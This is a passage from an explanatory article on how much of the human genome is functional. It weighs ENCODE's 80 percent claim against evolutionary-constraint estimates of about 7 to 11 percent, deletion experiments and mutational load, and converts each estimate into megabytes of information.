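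These cases prove that functional DNA can escape the evolutionary test, but three sites near one group of genes are a poor basis for estimating how much does. Kellis and colleagues also argued that the biochemical percentages might be too low, since ENCODE had examined only some cell states, and that many functional sites may remain to be found, since common diseases have many weak genetic influences. But they conceded that a vast part of the genome seemed to be evolving neutrally despite reproducible activity. In its 2007 pilot project, the consortium had likewise proposed a large pool of elements that were active but of no specific benefit. In 2014 Kellis and colleagues offered no replacement for the 80 percent figure, and wrote that the maps were far more important than any interim estimate of the functional share.

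The molecular biologist John Mattick goes further in *The Human Genome: RNA Machine*. He argues that most of the genome may be functional, and that biologists missed this because they carried over an assumption from bacteria, in which most genes code for proteins. He thinks much of the human genome outside the protein-coding sequence codes for RNAs that regulate development. He and his colleagues point to noncoding RNAs that appear only in particular tissues or at particular stages, which doesn't look like random transcription. They also call the evolutionary test circular, because it often uses old transposons as its example of DNA without function, and whether they have functions is part of the dispute.

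The ENCODE results persuaded others. In Scientific American's *Revolutionary Genetics Research Shows RNA May Rule Our Genome*, Thomas Gingeras, who worked on the project's RNA data, describes how biologists had thought that genes were surrounded by vast stretches of DNA with no function, until the team found that cells transcribe at least 75 percent of the genome at one time or another.

Much of this dispute concerns long noncoding RNAs, which are over 200 bases long and don't code for protein. The biochemist Larry Moran reports on his blog, Sandwalk, that the gene catalogue GENCODE now lists 35,899 genes for them. He thinks fewer than 1,000 are genuine and says good evidence of function exists for only a few hundred. He cites a 2022 review in which Chris Ponting and Wilfried Haerty argue that most long noncoding RNAs are noise or have minor regulatory roles, and that relatively few are central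 to development or physiology. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) also leaves the burden of proof with those who claim function, while Mattick's side gives more weight to the regularity of transcription.

Neither answer would justify using 80 percent as a measure of functional information. If all 35,899 RNAs are functional and each has 2,000 bases left after the cell removes its introns, together they cover 72 million bases, or 2.3 percent of the genome. And if an RNA still works even though most of its bases have changed since the human and mouse lineages split, few of those bases had to be the specific ones they were. Mattick's supporters could still be right that such an RNA is useful, but its function would require few bits of information relative to the number of bases it takes up.

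### Random and foreign DNA as a control

Several groups have since run versions of Eddy's experiment. Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023) put 18,000 bases of randomly generated sequence into yeast. The cells transcribed it from many starting points and produced RNA in amounts comparable to those from yeast's own genes. Luthra and colleagues (2024) found that yeast cells transcribed more than 99 percent of the bases in DNA that had no evolutionary history in yeast. By the standard of the 2012 paper, nearly all of this DNA would count as functional.

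Yeast, however, is a poor model for a human cell. Its genome is small and crowded with genes, so it has less useless DNA to keep inactive. Camellato and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the same DNA in yeast and in mouse embryonic stem cells. They reversed a stretch of 101,000 bases around a human gene, *HPRT1*, without swapping the bases for their complements, so that ATGCTCG would become GCTCGTA. This preserves the proportions of the bases and the repetitiveness of the sequence but destroys its genes and binding sites. The reversed DNA was active throughout in yeast but produced no detectable transcription in the mouse cells.

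This result counts against the simplest version of the noise argument, that mammalian cells transcribe whatever DNA they have. But the silent DNA acquired repressive histone marks in the mouse cells, and ENCODE included such marks in its 80 percent total. ENCODE would therefore count this DNA as functional, even though a count of RNA would class it as inactive. The experiment also tested only one sequence in one type of cell, while ENCODE combined results from 147 types.

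Luthra and colleagues shuffled human DNA, preserving how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs, and used computer models to predict which chromatin marks the shuffled DNA would carry in human cells. Marks associated with regulation were common in the predictions, varied between cell types, and occurred together much as they do in real DNA. This weakens Mattick's argument from tissue-specific activity, because each cell type has its own set of transcription factors and will therefore activate different accidental binding sites. Very high predicted activity was rare in the shuffled DNA, so a strong signal is better evidence of selection than a weak one. Kellis and colleagues had similarly found that regions with stronger signals in the ENCODE data were generally better conserved.

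A Japanese group had made a human cell line that provides a larger natural control, with 35 million bases of plant DNA, about 350 times the length of the reversed *HPRT1* stretch. Plants and animals diverged so long ago that plant DNA should lack the regulatory sequences a human cell responds to. Brett Adey and Austen Ganley of the University of Auckland first checked that the plant DNA was effectively random to a human cell, then counted the places where transcription starts per 1,000 bases of noncoding DNA. Moran (Sandwalk, 2025) took the activity of the plant DNA as support for the junk DNA model, and Adey and Ganley thought that background noise could explain a large amount of human transcription.

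Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pervasive transcription in the human genome exceeds background noise* that human DNA is transcribed more than chance would produce. Cai (2026) explains in *"Dark" or "Junk"?* that they ran Puffin-D, a neural network that predicts where transcription starts, on reversed and shuffled versions of the human genome and took its predictions as the background. This method covers far more sequence than anyone could put into a cell, but a network trained on real DNA may be unreliable on DNA unlike any in its training data.

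Even if the human genome is more active than random DNA, not all of the excess activity is functional in the selected-effect sense. Many transposons evolved their own promoters because transcription helps them make more copies. A dead transposon may keep part of its promoter for millions of years. That remnant would then add to the genome's activity without benefiting the person carrying it. Random DNA controls for accidental binding sites, but not for remnants of promoters that selection once favoured in transposons.

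### Deleting DNA

Deleting DNA is a more direct test of its function. Nóbrega and colleagues (2004) deleted two gene deserts, long stretches without protein-coding genes, from mouse genomes. One was about 1.5 million bases long and the other about 845,000. Together, the deserts contained 1,243 noncoding sequences that are similar in humans and rodents. Mice lacking either stretch on both chromosomes were viable, and the researchers could not tell them from ordinary mice in growth, fertility, lifespan or general health.

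The mice show that a mammal can live in a laboratory without a million bases of its DNA. It is less clear whether it could do so in the wild, because selection can remove a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 1 percent, an effect too small to detect by comparing a few dozen mice. Other researchers also obtained viable mice after deleting "ultraconserved" elements, which are some of the best-preserved DNA in mammals, so judging function by deletion experiments like these will underestimate it. The two deserts also make up less than 0.1 percent of the mouse genome, and Nóbrega and colleagues chose them because they looked dispensable.

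People carry large deletions as well. Among 14,623 individuals, geneticists found 47 deletions of more than a million bases. Most such deletions affect only one of a person's two copies of a chromosome, so the other copy can often compensate for the loss.

Two papers in *Science* in 2025 made it possible to test many deletions at once. Koeppel and colleagues used a form of gene editing to insert up to 1,697 recombination sites into the repeats of a human cell line. An enzyme then joined pairs of these sites at random, which deleted, flipped or moved the DNA between them. This gave each cell over 100 rearrangements, many a million bases or longer. When the researchers followed the cells over time, shorter rearrangements that avoided essential genes survived best. In 29 cell lines they examined closely, deletions changed the activity of genes inside the deleted stretch but not of those nearby.

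Pinglay and colleagues developed a related method, Genome-Shuffle-seq, that generates thousands of rearrangements in mammalian cells and identifies both the rearrangement and its effect on gene activity in single cells. Both methods could eventually show how much DNA a cell can lose and still divide. They would not test most of what a genome does, because a cell in a dish doesn't have to build a heart or a cortex and can survive without enhancers that an embryo needs. Experiments on such cells are best suited to finding DNA that every cell needs, and they can't establish that the rest is junk.

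### From functional elements to candidates

ENCODE has worded its claims more carefully since 2012. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes the project's marks as pointing to candidate regulatory elements that "may serve functional roles". The project's registry of these candidates leaves out most of the RNA and broad histone marks that produced the 80 percent figure. The 2020 version, described in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, had 926,535 human elements, averaging 264 bases each. Together they covered 7.9 percent of the genome, or about 245 million bases (61 MB).

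The registry has since more than doubled. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) lists 2.37 million human elements. If their average length hasn't changed, they cover about 626 million bases, which is 20 percent of the genome or 156 MB. The increase came from new data sets and better methods, so it is partly another case of the total growing with each experiment. It could also reflect real enhancers in cell types ENCODE hadn't studied before.

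UMass Chan Medical School's *UMass Chan scientists annotate largest map yet of human genome's regulatory switches* (2026) quotes Zhiping Weng, one of the leaders of the work, as saying that more than 90 percent of the human elements now have "some form of functional measurement". Having such a measurement means only that an element has been tested, and a test can come out negative. Some tests do identify a specific function. For example, Weng's team linked variants that affect red blood cells to regulatory DNA for *KLF1*, a gene that controls how those cells develop, and disrupting one of the regulatory regions reduced the gene's activity.

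The most common large-scale test is a reporter assay. Researchers attach each candidate to a gene whose RNA they can count, insert the pair into cells and see whether the candidate changes the amount of RNA. *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* describes tests of more than 680,000 sequences, mostly from the registry, in three cell types. About 42 percent were active. Multiplying the size of the registry by 0.42 wouldn't give a reliable count of functional elements, because an element that does nothing in these cells may work in others, and an element that drives a reporter gene may have no effect in its normal place in the genome. Accidental binding sites can also drive a reporter gene.

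Later ENCODE work has concentrated on which element controls which gene. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* (2026) lists more than 92 million links between enhancers and genes across 1,458 samples of cells and tissues. One enhancer can be linked to several genes and in many samples, so more links don't imply more functional bases.

The argument over the word "junk" continued in September 2026, when Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, wrote that a paper in *Cell* had declared a "paradigm shift" against junk DNA. In *Intelligent Design Bears Good Scientific Fruit in the Study of 'Junk DNA'* (2026), Luskin treats the discovery of functions in noncoding DNA as a successful prediction of intelligent design and a failure of evolutionary biology. But evolutionary biologists already expected some noncoding DNA to be functional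 before Ohno's paper. To overturn their estimate, someone would have to count the functional bases and show that they make up most of the genome.

### What 80 percent would mean in megabytes

At the full 2 bits per base, ENCODE's 80 percent of the genome would hold 620 MB of functional information. A compressor can reduce the entire genome to 539 MB, so even someone who accepts the 80 percent should not accept 620 MB as the length of the shortest description.

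As an estimate of selected-effect function, 620 MB is probably too high. It includes accidental transcription and binding, the remains of transposons, and the marks cells use to silence them. It also counts whole regions of hundreds of bases when the function may depend on a dozen. ENCODE must have missed some functional DNA, because it could not map short pieces of sequence to some highly repetitive regions and had not examined every cell type. These omissions are probably smaller than the excess, but they mean that 620 MB isn't a strict maximum. The only strict maximum is still the 775 MB of the whole sequence.

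The registry is a better starting point for regulatory DNA, at 61 MB in the 2020 version and perhaps 156 MB now. Protein-coding sequence would add only about 8 MB to either figure. Both figures include every base in each element, and they include elements that may do nothing for the organism. Biologists can use biochemical activity to decide where to look for function and in which cells. To find out whether a particular base is needed for that function, they have to change it or find out what happened to people and animals in which it changed.

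## Measuring the fraction under evolutionary constraint

Mutation has changed nearly every base of the genome during the history of mammals, but functional bases differ between species less often than other bases. This evolutionary constraint is the main evidence for how much of the genome has a selected-effect function. The best estimates range from about 7 to 11 percent of the genome.

However, constraint shows that a base mattered to the ancestors of the species compared, and some of those bases may no longer matter in humans.

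### How a comparison of species gives a percentage

A program first aligns the genomes, matching each human base with the bases in other species that descend from the same ancestral base. Alignment alone doesn't show that a sequence is functional. When the first mouse genome sequence appeared in 2002, researchers could align about 40 percent of the human genome with it, but most of that was nonfunctional sequence that was still similar enough to match.

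The next step is to find the neutral rate, the rate at which DNA changes when selection doesn't act on it. The usual yardstick is ancestral repeats, which are dead transposons that inserted themselves before the species split. Humans and mice inherited the same copies, and hardly any of them do anything useful. In the 2002 comparison, the human and mouse versions were 66.7 percent identical. The other 33.3 percent understates the number of substitutions (changes of one letter into another), because some sites changed more than once. If every letter is equally likely to change into every other, the corrected number per site is

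d = −¾ × ln(1 − 4p/3)

where p is the share of sites that differ. With p at 0.333, d is 0.44. The researchers used a more detailed model and got 0.46 to 0.47.

The program then scores each base by subtracting the observed number of substitutions from the expected number, a difference that Davydov, Goode and colleagues (2010) call "rejected substitutions" in *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint Using GERP++*. In their family tree of 34 mammals, a neutral site should have undergone 5.83 substitutions. If the letters at a site best fit a rate of change one fifth of the neutral rate, the observed number is 0.2 × 5.83 = 1.17, and selection has presumably rejected the other 4.66. A site that changed at the neutral rate would score 0, and one that changed one and a half times as fast would score −2.9.

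A neutral base can still get a high score by chance. If substitutions happen at random, a neutral site with 5.83 expected substitutions has a probability of e^−5.83, or 0.3 percent, of undergoing none, so a neutral genome of 3.1 billion bases would contain about 9 million such sites. With only a human and a mouse to compare, 63 percent of neutral sites would have undergone no substitution, so a match at a single base is almost no evidence of constraint. Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by scoring runs of neighbouring bases together or by adding species.

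Researchers can estimate the total without determining whether each base is constrained. They compare the distribution of scores across the whole genome with the distribution in ancestral repeats, and measure the excess of high scores in the genome. Suppose that, based on the repeats, we would expect 600,000 stretches of neutral DNA to have scores in a certain range, and the genome has a million stretches in that range. About 400,000 of them are then under constraint, although the comparison doesn't show which ones.

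### From 5 percent to 7 percent

The 2002 estimate used this excess. The researchers divided the aligned sequence into 14.3 million windows of 50 bases and found that at least 20.8 percent of the windows were better conserved than ancestral repeats would predict. Together, the windows covered 25.2 percent of the genome, so the constrained share of the genome was 20.8 percent of 25.2 percent, or about 5 percent. Other window sizes and filters mostly gave estimates between 4.8 and 6.1 percent. A window with a moderately high conservation score of 2 had a 52 percent chance of being under selection, compared with over 93 percent for a window scoring above 4.

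Protein-coding sequence could account for less than a third of the total. *Genome-Wide Identification of Human Functional DNA Using a Neutral Indel Model* (2006) still called this surprising, because biologists knew of no other large class of functional DNA. The 5 percent is the share of 50-base windows under constraint, though, and a window can be under constraint when only some of its bases matter. The method also could not detect DNA that mattered in humans but not in mice.

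With 34 mammals, Davydov and colleagues could look for shorter stretches. Their program, GERP++, joined neighbouring high-scoring bases into 1.35 million constrained elements averaging 159 bases. Together these covered 215 million bases, or about 7 percent of the genome. To check for false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns of the alignment, which destroys real elements, and counted the elements the program still found. They estimated the constrained fraction at 6 to 8 percent.

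An older program, phastCons, found only 4 percent of the genome constrained in placental mammals. GERP++ covered 90 percent of what phastCons had found, plus a lot of sequence in between. In a protein-coding gene, for example, the third letter of a triplet can often change freely, so a program that breaks its elements at such letters will report many short pieces where GERP++ reports one long one. The 7 percent from GERP++ is therefore the share of the genome inside constrained elements, including some bases that are free to change.

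### Why Zoonomia reports both 10.7 and 3.5 percent

The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 species of placental mammals. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) used this alignment in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* to estimate that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7 percent of the human genome, are under constraint. They could individually identify only 101 million of these bases, or 3.3 percent of the genome.

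The more familiar 3.5 percent refers to the same 101 million bases. Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, divided them by the 2.85 billion bases that had a score, not by the whole genome. Dividing the 332 million bases by the same total gives 11.6 percent, the figure in Ponting's commentary *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023).

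The larger number comes from comparing the scores of the whole genome with those of ancestral repeats, as in 2002. For the smaller one, Christmas and colleagues tested each base separately and set the threshold so that about 5 percent of the bases they accepted as constrained would be false positives. About 96 million of the 101 million should therefore be constrained. When they allowed 20 percent false positives, the count rose to 7.56 percent of the genome, or about 234 million bases, of which about 187 million should be constrained. The looser threshold should therefore add about 91 million constrained bases and 42 million false positives.

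A base that is identical in every aligned species is almost certainly under constraint. Christmas and colleagues found 3.6 million such sites, 19,000 times as many as chance would produce. Chance would thus have left only about 190, which implies that a neutral site should have undergone 16 or 17 substitutions across the tree.

If selection removed only half of the changes at a base, about 8 would remain. A neutral base, where 16.6 changes are expected, has about a 1.6 percent chance of undergoing 8 or fewer. Among some 2.8 billion neutral bases, about 44 million would therefore look at least as conserved by chance. As a result, most of the 332 million bases can't pass an individual test, even though they raise the total. Testing individual bases is even harder in practice, because many have no counterpart in some of the species.

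The scores seem to work for single bases. In coding sequence, 74 percent of the bases where every change would alter the protein passed the individual test, compared with 18.5 percent of those where no change would. Outside coding sequence, the scores support the doubts about biochemical activity as evidence of function. Christmas and colleagues predicted 15.6 million binding sites for transcription factors, covering 5.7 percent of the genome, and found constraint at only 1.9 million of them, covering 0.8 percent. But almost half of the 101 million constrained bases lay where ENCODE had annotated nothing, so ENCODE's maps also miss functional DNA.

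The estimate of 332 million bases is less certain than its formal error suggests. Resampling the ancestral repeats changed it by less than 2 million bases, but the same method gave 359 million for the chimpanzee, whose genome is very similar to ours, and 239 million for the mouse. Christmas and colleagues could not tell whether such differences were real or came from the quality of the genome sequences and the choice of species. In their preprint, Sullivan and colleagues still quoted the human total as about 13 percent.

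### Turnover

Two species share constraint at a base only if the base mattered in both lineages. A comparison with mice therefore misses DNA that became functional in our ancestors after the two lineages split, and DNA that kept its function in us but lost it in mice. The site that helps primates switch off fetal haemoglobin genes is one example. This gain and loss of function, called turnover, makes estimates based on comparisons with distant species too low.

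In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) measured turnover using insertions and deletions (indels). In neutral DNA, indels fall more or less at random. If they are 50 bases apart on average, the probability of a 300-base run without one is (1 − 1/50)^300, or about 0.2 percent. The real genome contains far more long runs than this predicts, presumably because selection removed the indels that fell in functional DNA.

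A functional segment is usually shorter than the run that contains it, because the nearest indel on each side lies some way beyond the segment's edge. Rands and colleagues therefore subtracted twice the average spacing from the length of each excess run. In the example, they would count 300 − 2 × 50 = 200 bases as constrained. They did this separately for 20 classes of DNA with different proportions of G and C, because the indel rate varies with that proportion.

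The amount of shared constrained sequence fell steadily as the distance between species increased. Distance in this table is the number of substitutions per site in ancestral repeats.

| Human compared with | Distance | Constrained bases |
|---|---|---|
| Rhinoceros | 0.313 | 111–112 million |
| Horse | 0.339 | 111–112 million |
| Dog | 0.407 | 101–102 million |
| Guinea pig | 0.517 | 82–83 million |
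| Mouse | 0.627 | 69 million |

The amount didn't fall in this way in simulations without turnover. The sequence with signs of constraint in only some lineages was also rich in ENCODE's marks of open chromatin, binding and enhancers, which would be odd if those signs were an artefact of the method.

Rands and colleagues then assumed that functional DNA turns over at a constant rate, like radioactive decay. If a genome has a functional bases of some type, the number it still shares with a species at distance d is

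a × e^(−b × d)

where b is the turnover rate. For noncoding DNA they estimated b at 2.48, so half of the shared sequence is gone at a distance of 0.28. That corresponds to 127 million years, counted along both branches, so two species would share half of their functional noncoding DNA if their common ancestor lived about 64 million years ago. Coding DNA has a half-life of about 1.3 billion years. By the distance of the mouse, the formula leaves 86 percent of the coding sequence but only 21 percent of the noncoding.

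At a distance of zero, no sequence has had time to gain or lose function, so the formula gives the amount that is functional in humans now. Rands and colleagues fitted separate turnover rates for coding sequence, enhancers and several other types of DNA, then added up the resulting amounts. The total was 253 million bases, or 8.2 percent of the genome, with a confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2 percent.

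More than half of that total is extrapolated, since the largest amount Rands and colleagues measured directly between humans and another species was about 112 million bases. The confidence interval leaves out some of the resulting uncertainty. The model assumes that the amount of functional DNA has stayed constant and that every element of a given type turns over at the same rate, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. They also conceded that they might have overestimated turnover, which would make the extrapolated total too high. But their simulations suggested that the method underestimates the constrained sequence that two species share.

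Turnover doesn't always change what the DNA does. A binding site can disappear after a similar one has evolved nearby, leaving the gene under the same control. Rands and colleagues cite work on two transcription factors in the liver, in which only 7 to 14 percent of binding events were shared between humans and mice. They also cite work in which human heart enhancers still functioned in mouse embryos. A count of functional information depends only on the amount present at one time, regardless of its age.

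Zoonomia's total is about a third higher than that of Rands and colleagues. Its 240 species include many primates, so it can detect some constraint that a comparison with mice would miss, but it does not explicitly correct for turnover. Ponting, who worked on both the 2014 estimate and its predecessor, welcomed the larger number as important but pointed out that the Zoonomia methods did not account for known variation in mutation rates over regions of about 10 million bases.

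The indel method also detects a somewhat different set of bases. Losing one letter from a gene shifts all the triplets after it, so selection removes indels even where a substitution would be harmless. Selection also removes indels from a spacer that has to hold two binding sites a certain distance apart. Such DNA has a function, but it carries less information than its number of bases suggests.

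### What primates add

Comparing humans only with close relatives would avoid extrapolation, but close relatives have had little time to diverge. Zoonomia included 43 primates, whose combined branches made up about a tenth of the length of the whole tree. That is roughly 1.7 expected substitutions per neutral site, so about 19 percent of neutral sites would have stayed the same by chance.

Kuderna, Ulirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, assembled genomes for 187 more primate species, bringing the total to nearly half of all living primate species. This made the total branch length of the primate tree 2.8 times as long. Across this larger tree, a neutral site should have undergone 4 to 5 substitutions, so only about 1 percent of neutral sites would be unchanged by chance.

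That was still too few to test single bases well. At a lenient threshold, 3.1 percent of human bases appeared constrained across primates, compared with 7.1 percent across the 240 mammals. The threshold could wrongly count up to 5 percent of neutral bases as constrained, so neither number estimates the functional share. Kuderna and colleagues used phastCons to look for whole constrained elements and found that they covered 157 million bases, or 5.1 percent of the genome.

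The primate alignment is more useful for showing that recent function exists. Kuderna and colleagues identified 111,318 stretches of open chromatin and 267,410 binding sites that were constrained in primates but not in other placental mammals. These sites were also rich in variants that affect gene activity and human traits. At 10 bases each, the binding sites would add only 2.7 million bases, or about 0.1 percent of the genome. Among protein-coding exons (the parts of a gene that remain after the cell removes its introns) constrained in primates, 99 percent were also constrained in more distantly related animals, as expected from the slow turnover of coding DNA.

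To compare the two timescales, Sullivan and colleagues chose a primate threshold that selected about 101 million bases, the same number as in mammals. Only about 47 million bases were in both sets. Common variants at these shared bases explained 16.5 times as much of the inherited variation in human traits and diseases as an average variant. The ratio was 8.7 for bases constrained only in primates and 3.6 for those constrained only in mammals as a whole. Some bases that mattered throughout mammalian history may therefore matter less in humans now, while some of the newer functional bases have substantial effects.

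### Constraint among living people

Variation among people reflects more recent selection, and can reflect selection on functions that no other species has. Sullivan and colleagues examined variants from more than 140,000 people. If common variants occurred without regard to constraint, 3.53 percent of them would be at the 101 million bases that are significantly constrained in mammals. Only 1.85 percent were, just over half the expected share.

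Very large samples also make it possible to look for rare variants that are missing. In the long run, mutation adds new copies of a harmful variant as fast as selection removes them. The variant's frequency then settles at about

q = μ ÷ s

where μ is the mutation rate and s is the fraction by which one copy reduces the number of a carrier's offspring. With a mutation rate of 1.2 in 100 million per generation and a reduction of 2 percent, the frequency is 6 in 10 million. A sample of 71,702 people has 143,404 copies of the genome, so it would contain an average of only 0.09 copies of that variant.

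Dukler, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme purifying selection against point mutations in the human genome*, applied this idea to 71,702 genomes from gnomAD, a public collection of human sequences. They used the neighbouring bases, the local mutation rate and other features to predict how likely each site was to have a rare variant without selection. They then grouped similar sites and measured how far the number of rare variants fell below the prediction. For example, if they expected 1,000 rare variants in a group and found 780, they would infer that about 22 percent of the sites were under very strong selection. They estimated about 22 percent for coding bases where every change alters the protein.

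The shortfall was 46 percent at splice sites, which mark where the cell cuts introns out of an RNA, and 15 percent across all coding sequence. For the whole genome it was 0.4 to 0.7 percent, or 11 to 21 million bases, depending on the correction for errors in the predicted mutation rate. Dukler and colleagues found an apparent shortfall of 0.9 percent even in introns with no sign of constraint, and 0.3 percent in similar DNA between genes. Subtracting the first gave the lower total, and subtracting the second gave the higher one. The correction is therefore about as large as the result, but the shortfalls at splice sites and in coding sequence are much too large to be errors of this kind.

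Their results also help explain why mice can survive without "ultraconserved" elements. These elements have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years, but people had only 9 percent fewer rare variants in them than expected. A mutation that reduces the number of offspring by 0.3 to 0.5 percent would fit both observations, because it would almost never spread through a species but could persist for a while in a few people. An experiment on a few dozen mice would be too small to detect its effect.

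Constraint is hard to measure one base at a time, even with very large samples. According to *Mutation saturation for fitness effects at human CpG sites* (2021), a typical site mutates about once in 100 million generations, and the lines of descent connecting the people in a sample probably add up to far fewer generations than that, so a typical site with no variant may just not have mutated. The UK Biobank, with about half a million participants, adds more lines of descent, but many of them join within relatively few generations. Pooling sites, as Dukler and colleagues do, helps, but if selection varies within a pool, the result is an average weighted toward the weakly selected sites.

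Another approach combines variation among people with differences between humans and other primates. In *An evolutionary framework for measuring epigenomic information and estimating cell-type-specific fitness consequences*, Gulko and Siepel (2018) grouped bases by features such as open chromatin, RNA and position in a gene. Pooling tens of thousands of scattered bases with the same features can provide evidence that no single base could. For each group, the method compares the number of human variants and differences between species with the number in nearby neutral DNA. The result is a fitCons score, the estimated probability that a mutation at a base in the group would affect fitness.

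The preprint *How Much Information is Provided by Human Epigenomic Data?* uses about 50 human genomes, the genomes of several other primates, and data on activity in 115 cell types. It concludes that about 8 percent of bases are under constraint. It also expresses the effect of selection in bits, which gives a far smaller total of 13 megabits. An earlier version of the scores put the constrained share at 4.2 to 7.5 percent and showed little sign of turnover since humans and chimpanzees split. This is consistent with the half-life of 127 million years from Rands and colleagues, which would leave about 94 percent of functional noncoding DNA in common after the 5 to 7 million years the two lineages have been separate.

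Dukler and colleagues applied a related model to the whole genome and estimated that only 3.2 percent is under selection of any strength. Most of the gap again comes from a background correction. The model had classed 4.2 percent of the bases in apparently unconstrained introns as under selection, and the researchers subtracted this rate everywhere. Without the subtraction, their estimates for the different types of DNA add up to about 7 percent. The 4.2 percent had a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so it could be a modelling error or thinly scattered functional DNA. This uncertainty affects most of the genome, since more than three quarters of it lies in introns or between genes and has no constraint that phastCons can detect.

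### Comparing the estimates

The next table gives each estimate in millions of bases, with the storage it would need at the full 2 bits per base.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share | Million bases | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse, 2002 | windows of 50 bases | 5% | 140 | 35 MB |
| Davydov and colleagues | elements in 34 mammals | 7% | 215 | 54 MB |
| Rands and colleagues | segments with few indels, corrected for turnover | 8.2% | 253 | 63 MB |
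| Christmas and colleagues, total | excess over neutral scores in 240 mammals | 10.7% | 332 | 83 MB |
| Christmas and colleagues, single bases | bases that pass an individual test | 3.3% | 101 | 25 MB |
| Kuderna and colleagues | elements in 239 primates | 5.1% | 157 | 39 MB |
| Gulko and Siepel | bases under selection in humans and other primates | 8% | 248 | 62 MB |
| Dukler and colleagues, any selection | bases under selection since the split from chimpanzees | 3.2% | 92 | 23 MB |
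| Dukler and colleagues, very strong selection | missing rare variants in people | 0.4–0.7% | 11–21 | 3–5 MB |

The figures of 8, 8.2 and 10.7 percent are the most relevant to functional information because they are estimates of the total constrained fraction. Zoonomia's 3.3 percent is too low for this purpose because it leaves out every constrained base that the test can't distinguish from a neutral base conserved by chance. The 0.4 to 0.7 percent estimate leaves out even more, because most functional mutations do only slight harm. Selection can preserve a base over millions of years even if losing it has no noticeable effect in one lifetime.

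The agreement at around 8 percent is encouraging because the methods differ. Rands and colleagues used indels over tens of millions of years, while Gulko and Siepel used differences among primates and among people. But both depend on models with debatable assumptions, and changing one assumption can move the result as far as the 3.2 percent estimate.

### What could make the estimates too low

In humans, selection can't maintain a base that changes the number of offspring by less than about 1 in 10,000, because chance outweighs so small an effect. Such a base will look neutral even if it does something. It is hard to count these bases as functional information, because if selection can't stop a base from changing, the organism evidently doesn't need it to be a particular letter. Defenders of a larger functional share could reply that the effects of many such bases add up.

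Recently evolved function is a better reason to expect an underestimate. Comparing species can't detect a regulatory site that appeared in the last few hundred thousand years, because the site has no history of constraint. Rands and colleagues' correction covers such sites only if turnover continued at its old rate. At that rate there can't be many, since functional noncoding DNA gained in the human lineage after the split from chimpanzees would be only a few percent of the functional total.

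Any method that relies on substitutions will also miss DNA that matters only for its length, but this omission has little effect on the information estimate. If a thousand bases could be any letters, only their length needs to be recorded, which takes about 10 bits instead of 2,000.

If many ancestral repeats have functions, as Mattick suspects, they change more slowly than truly neutral DNA, and everything measured against them looks less constrained than it is. But in the 2002 comparison, coding sites where no change alters the protein had undergone about as many substitutions as the repeats, 0.46 to 0.47 per site. This check is imperfect because selection acts on some of those sites too. Indels provide stronger evidence that the repeats are mostly neutral. Repeats with many functional segments should contain an excess of long stretches without indels, but Rands and colleagues report that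 virtually all ancestral repeats show the pattern expected from random mutation.

### What could make the estimates too high

A stretch of DNA that rarely mutates will look conserved even if it does nothing. The 2002 comparison found that neutral rates vary across regions of 5 million bases, with a standard deviation of about 5 percent of the average. Davydov and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the neutral rate by changing the rate they used. An error of 5 percent changed the estimated amount of constrained sequence by about 8 percent, and an error of 10 percent changed it by about 15 percent. A 15 percent change would move an estimate of 7 percent to roughly 8 percent at most, so regional variation can't explain most of the constraint, though variation between neighbouring sites is harder to rule out.

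The frequencies of human variants can help distinguish selection from a low mutation rate. Both make variants scarce, but selection also keeps the variants that do occur at lower frequencies, which a low mutation rate should not do. In the data that Christmas and colleagues used, variants at constrained bases had an average frequency of 0.26 percent, compared with 0.40 percent elsewhere. Rands and colleagues did a similar check with rare indels and found that low mutation rates could not explain the constraint they saw in ENCODE's regions.

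Biased gene conversion is a subtler problem because it can look like selection. When the body makes eggs and sperm, the matching chromosomes from the two parents exchange pieces, and the cell repairs places where their letters disagree. The repair favours G and C over A and T, so a G or C can persist for millions of years without being useful.

*Interpreting mammalian synonymous site conservation in light of the unwanted transcript hypothesis* (2025) examines conservation at coding sites where no change alters the protein. About 21 percent of these sites were significantly conserved across mammals. Conserved sites with a G or C had more human variants than expected, which suggests biased repair. Conserved sites with an A or T had fewer, which suggests selection, since the repair bias works against A and T. Both processes therefore seem to contribute. Even if all these conserved sites were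 false positives, removing them would lower Zoonomia's total of 101 million conserved bases by only about 1 million. But biased repair also acts outside genes, where its effect on the total is less clear.

Alignment errors have already led to one large correction. An earlier analysis by members of the same group had led to an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of the genome was functional, but Rands and colleagues found that the alignments contained stretches that looked no more similar than unrelated DNA. Their new figures for pairs of species were 10 to 40 percent lower, mainly because they discarded these stretches. For the mouse and rat, the estimate fell from between 189 and 258 million bases to about 131 million. Errors can also hide constraint, because a program may fail to find the counterpart of a functional base in a distant species. Only 11 percent of the human genome aligns with at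 least 95 percent of Zoonomia's species, so the evidence for the rest comes from fewer species.

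## Checking the estimate against what selection can maintain

Every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. The larger the functional share of the genome, the more of these mutations do harm. Functional sequence decays unless selection removes harmful mutations as fast as they arise, so the functional share should have a ceiling, which biologists can calculate without comparing species. The ceiling depends heavily on how selection works. Some calculations put it at 1 percent of the genome, while others allow every base to be functional.

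### The classic load argument

At a mutation rate of 1.2 per 100 million bases per generation, a child's diploid genome of 6.2 billion bases has about 74 new mutations. *The Case for Junk DNA* gives a range of 70 to 150.

Harmful variants settle at a frequency of about μ ÷ s (mutation rate over cost per copy), and people have two copies of each site, so a fraction 2μ ÷ s of them carry a given variant. Each carrier loses s, which makes the average loss

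(2μ ÷ s) × s = 2μ

The strength of selection cancels out. A deadly mutation disappears at once, while a mild one spreads to many people before selection removes it, and both cost the population the same in total. If the effects of n such sites multiply, mean fitness compared with a person who has no harmful mutations is

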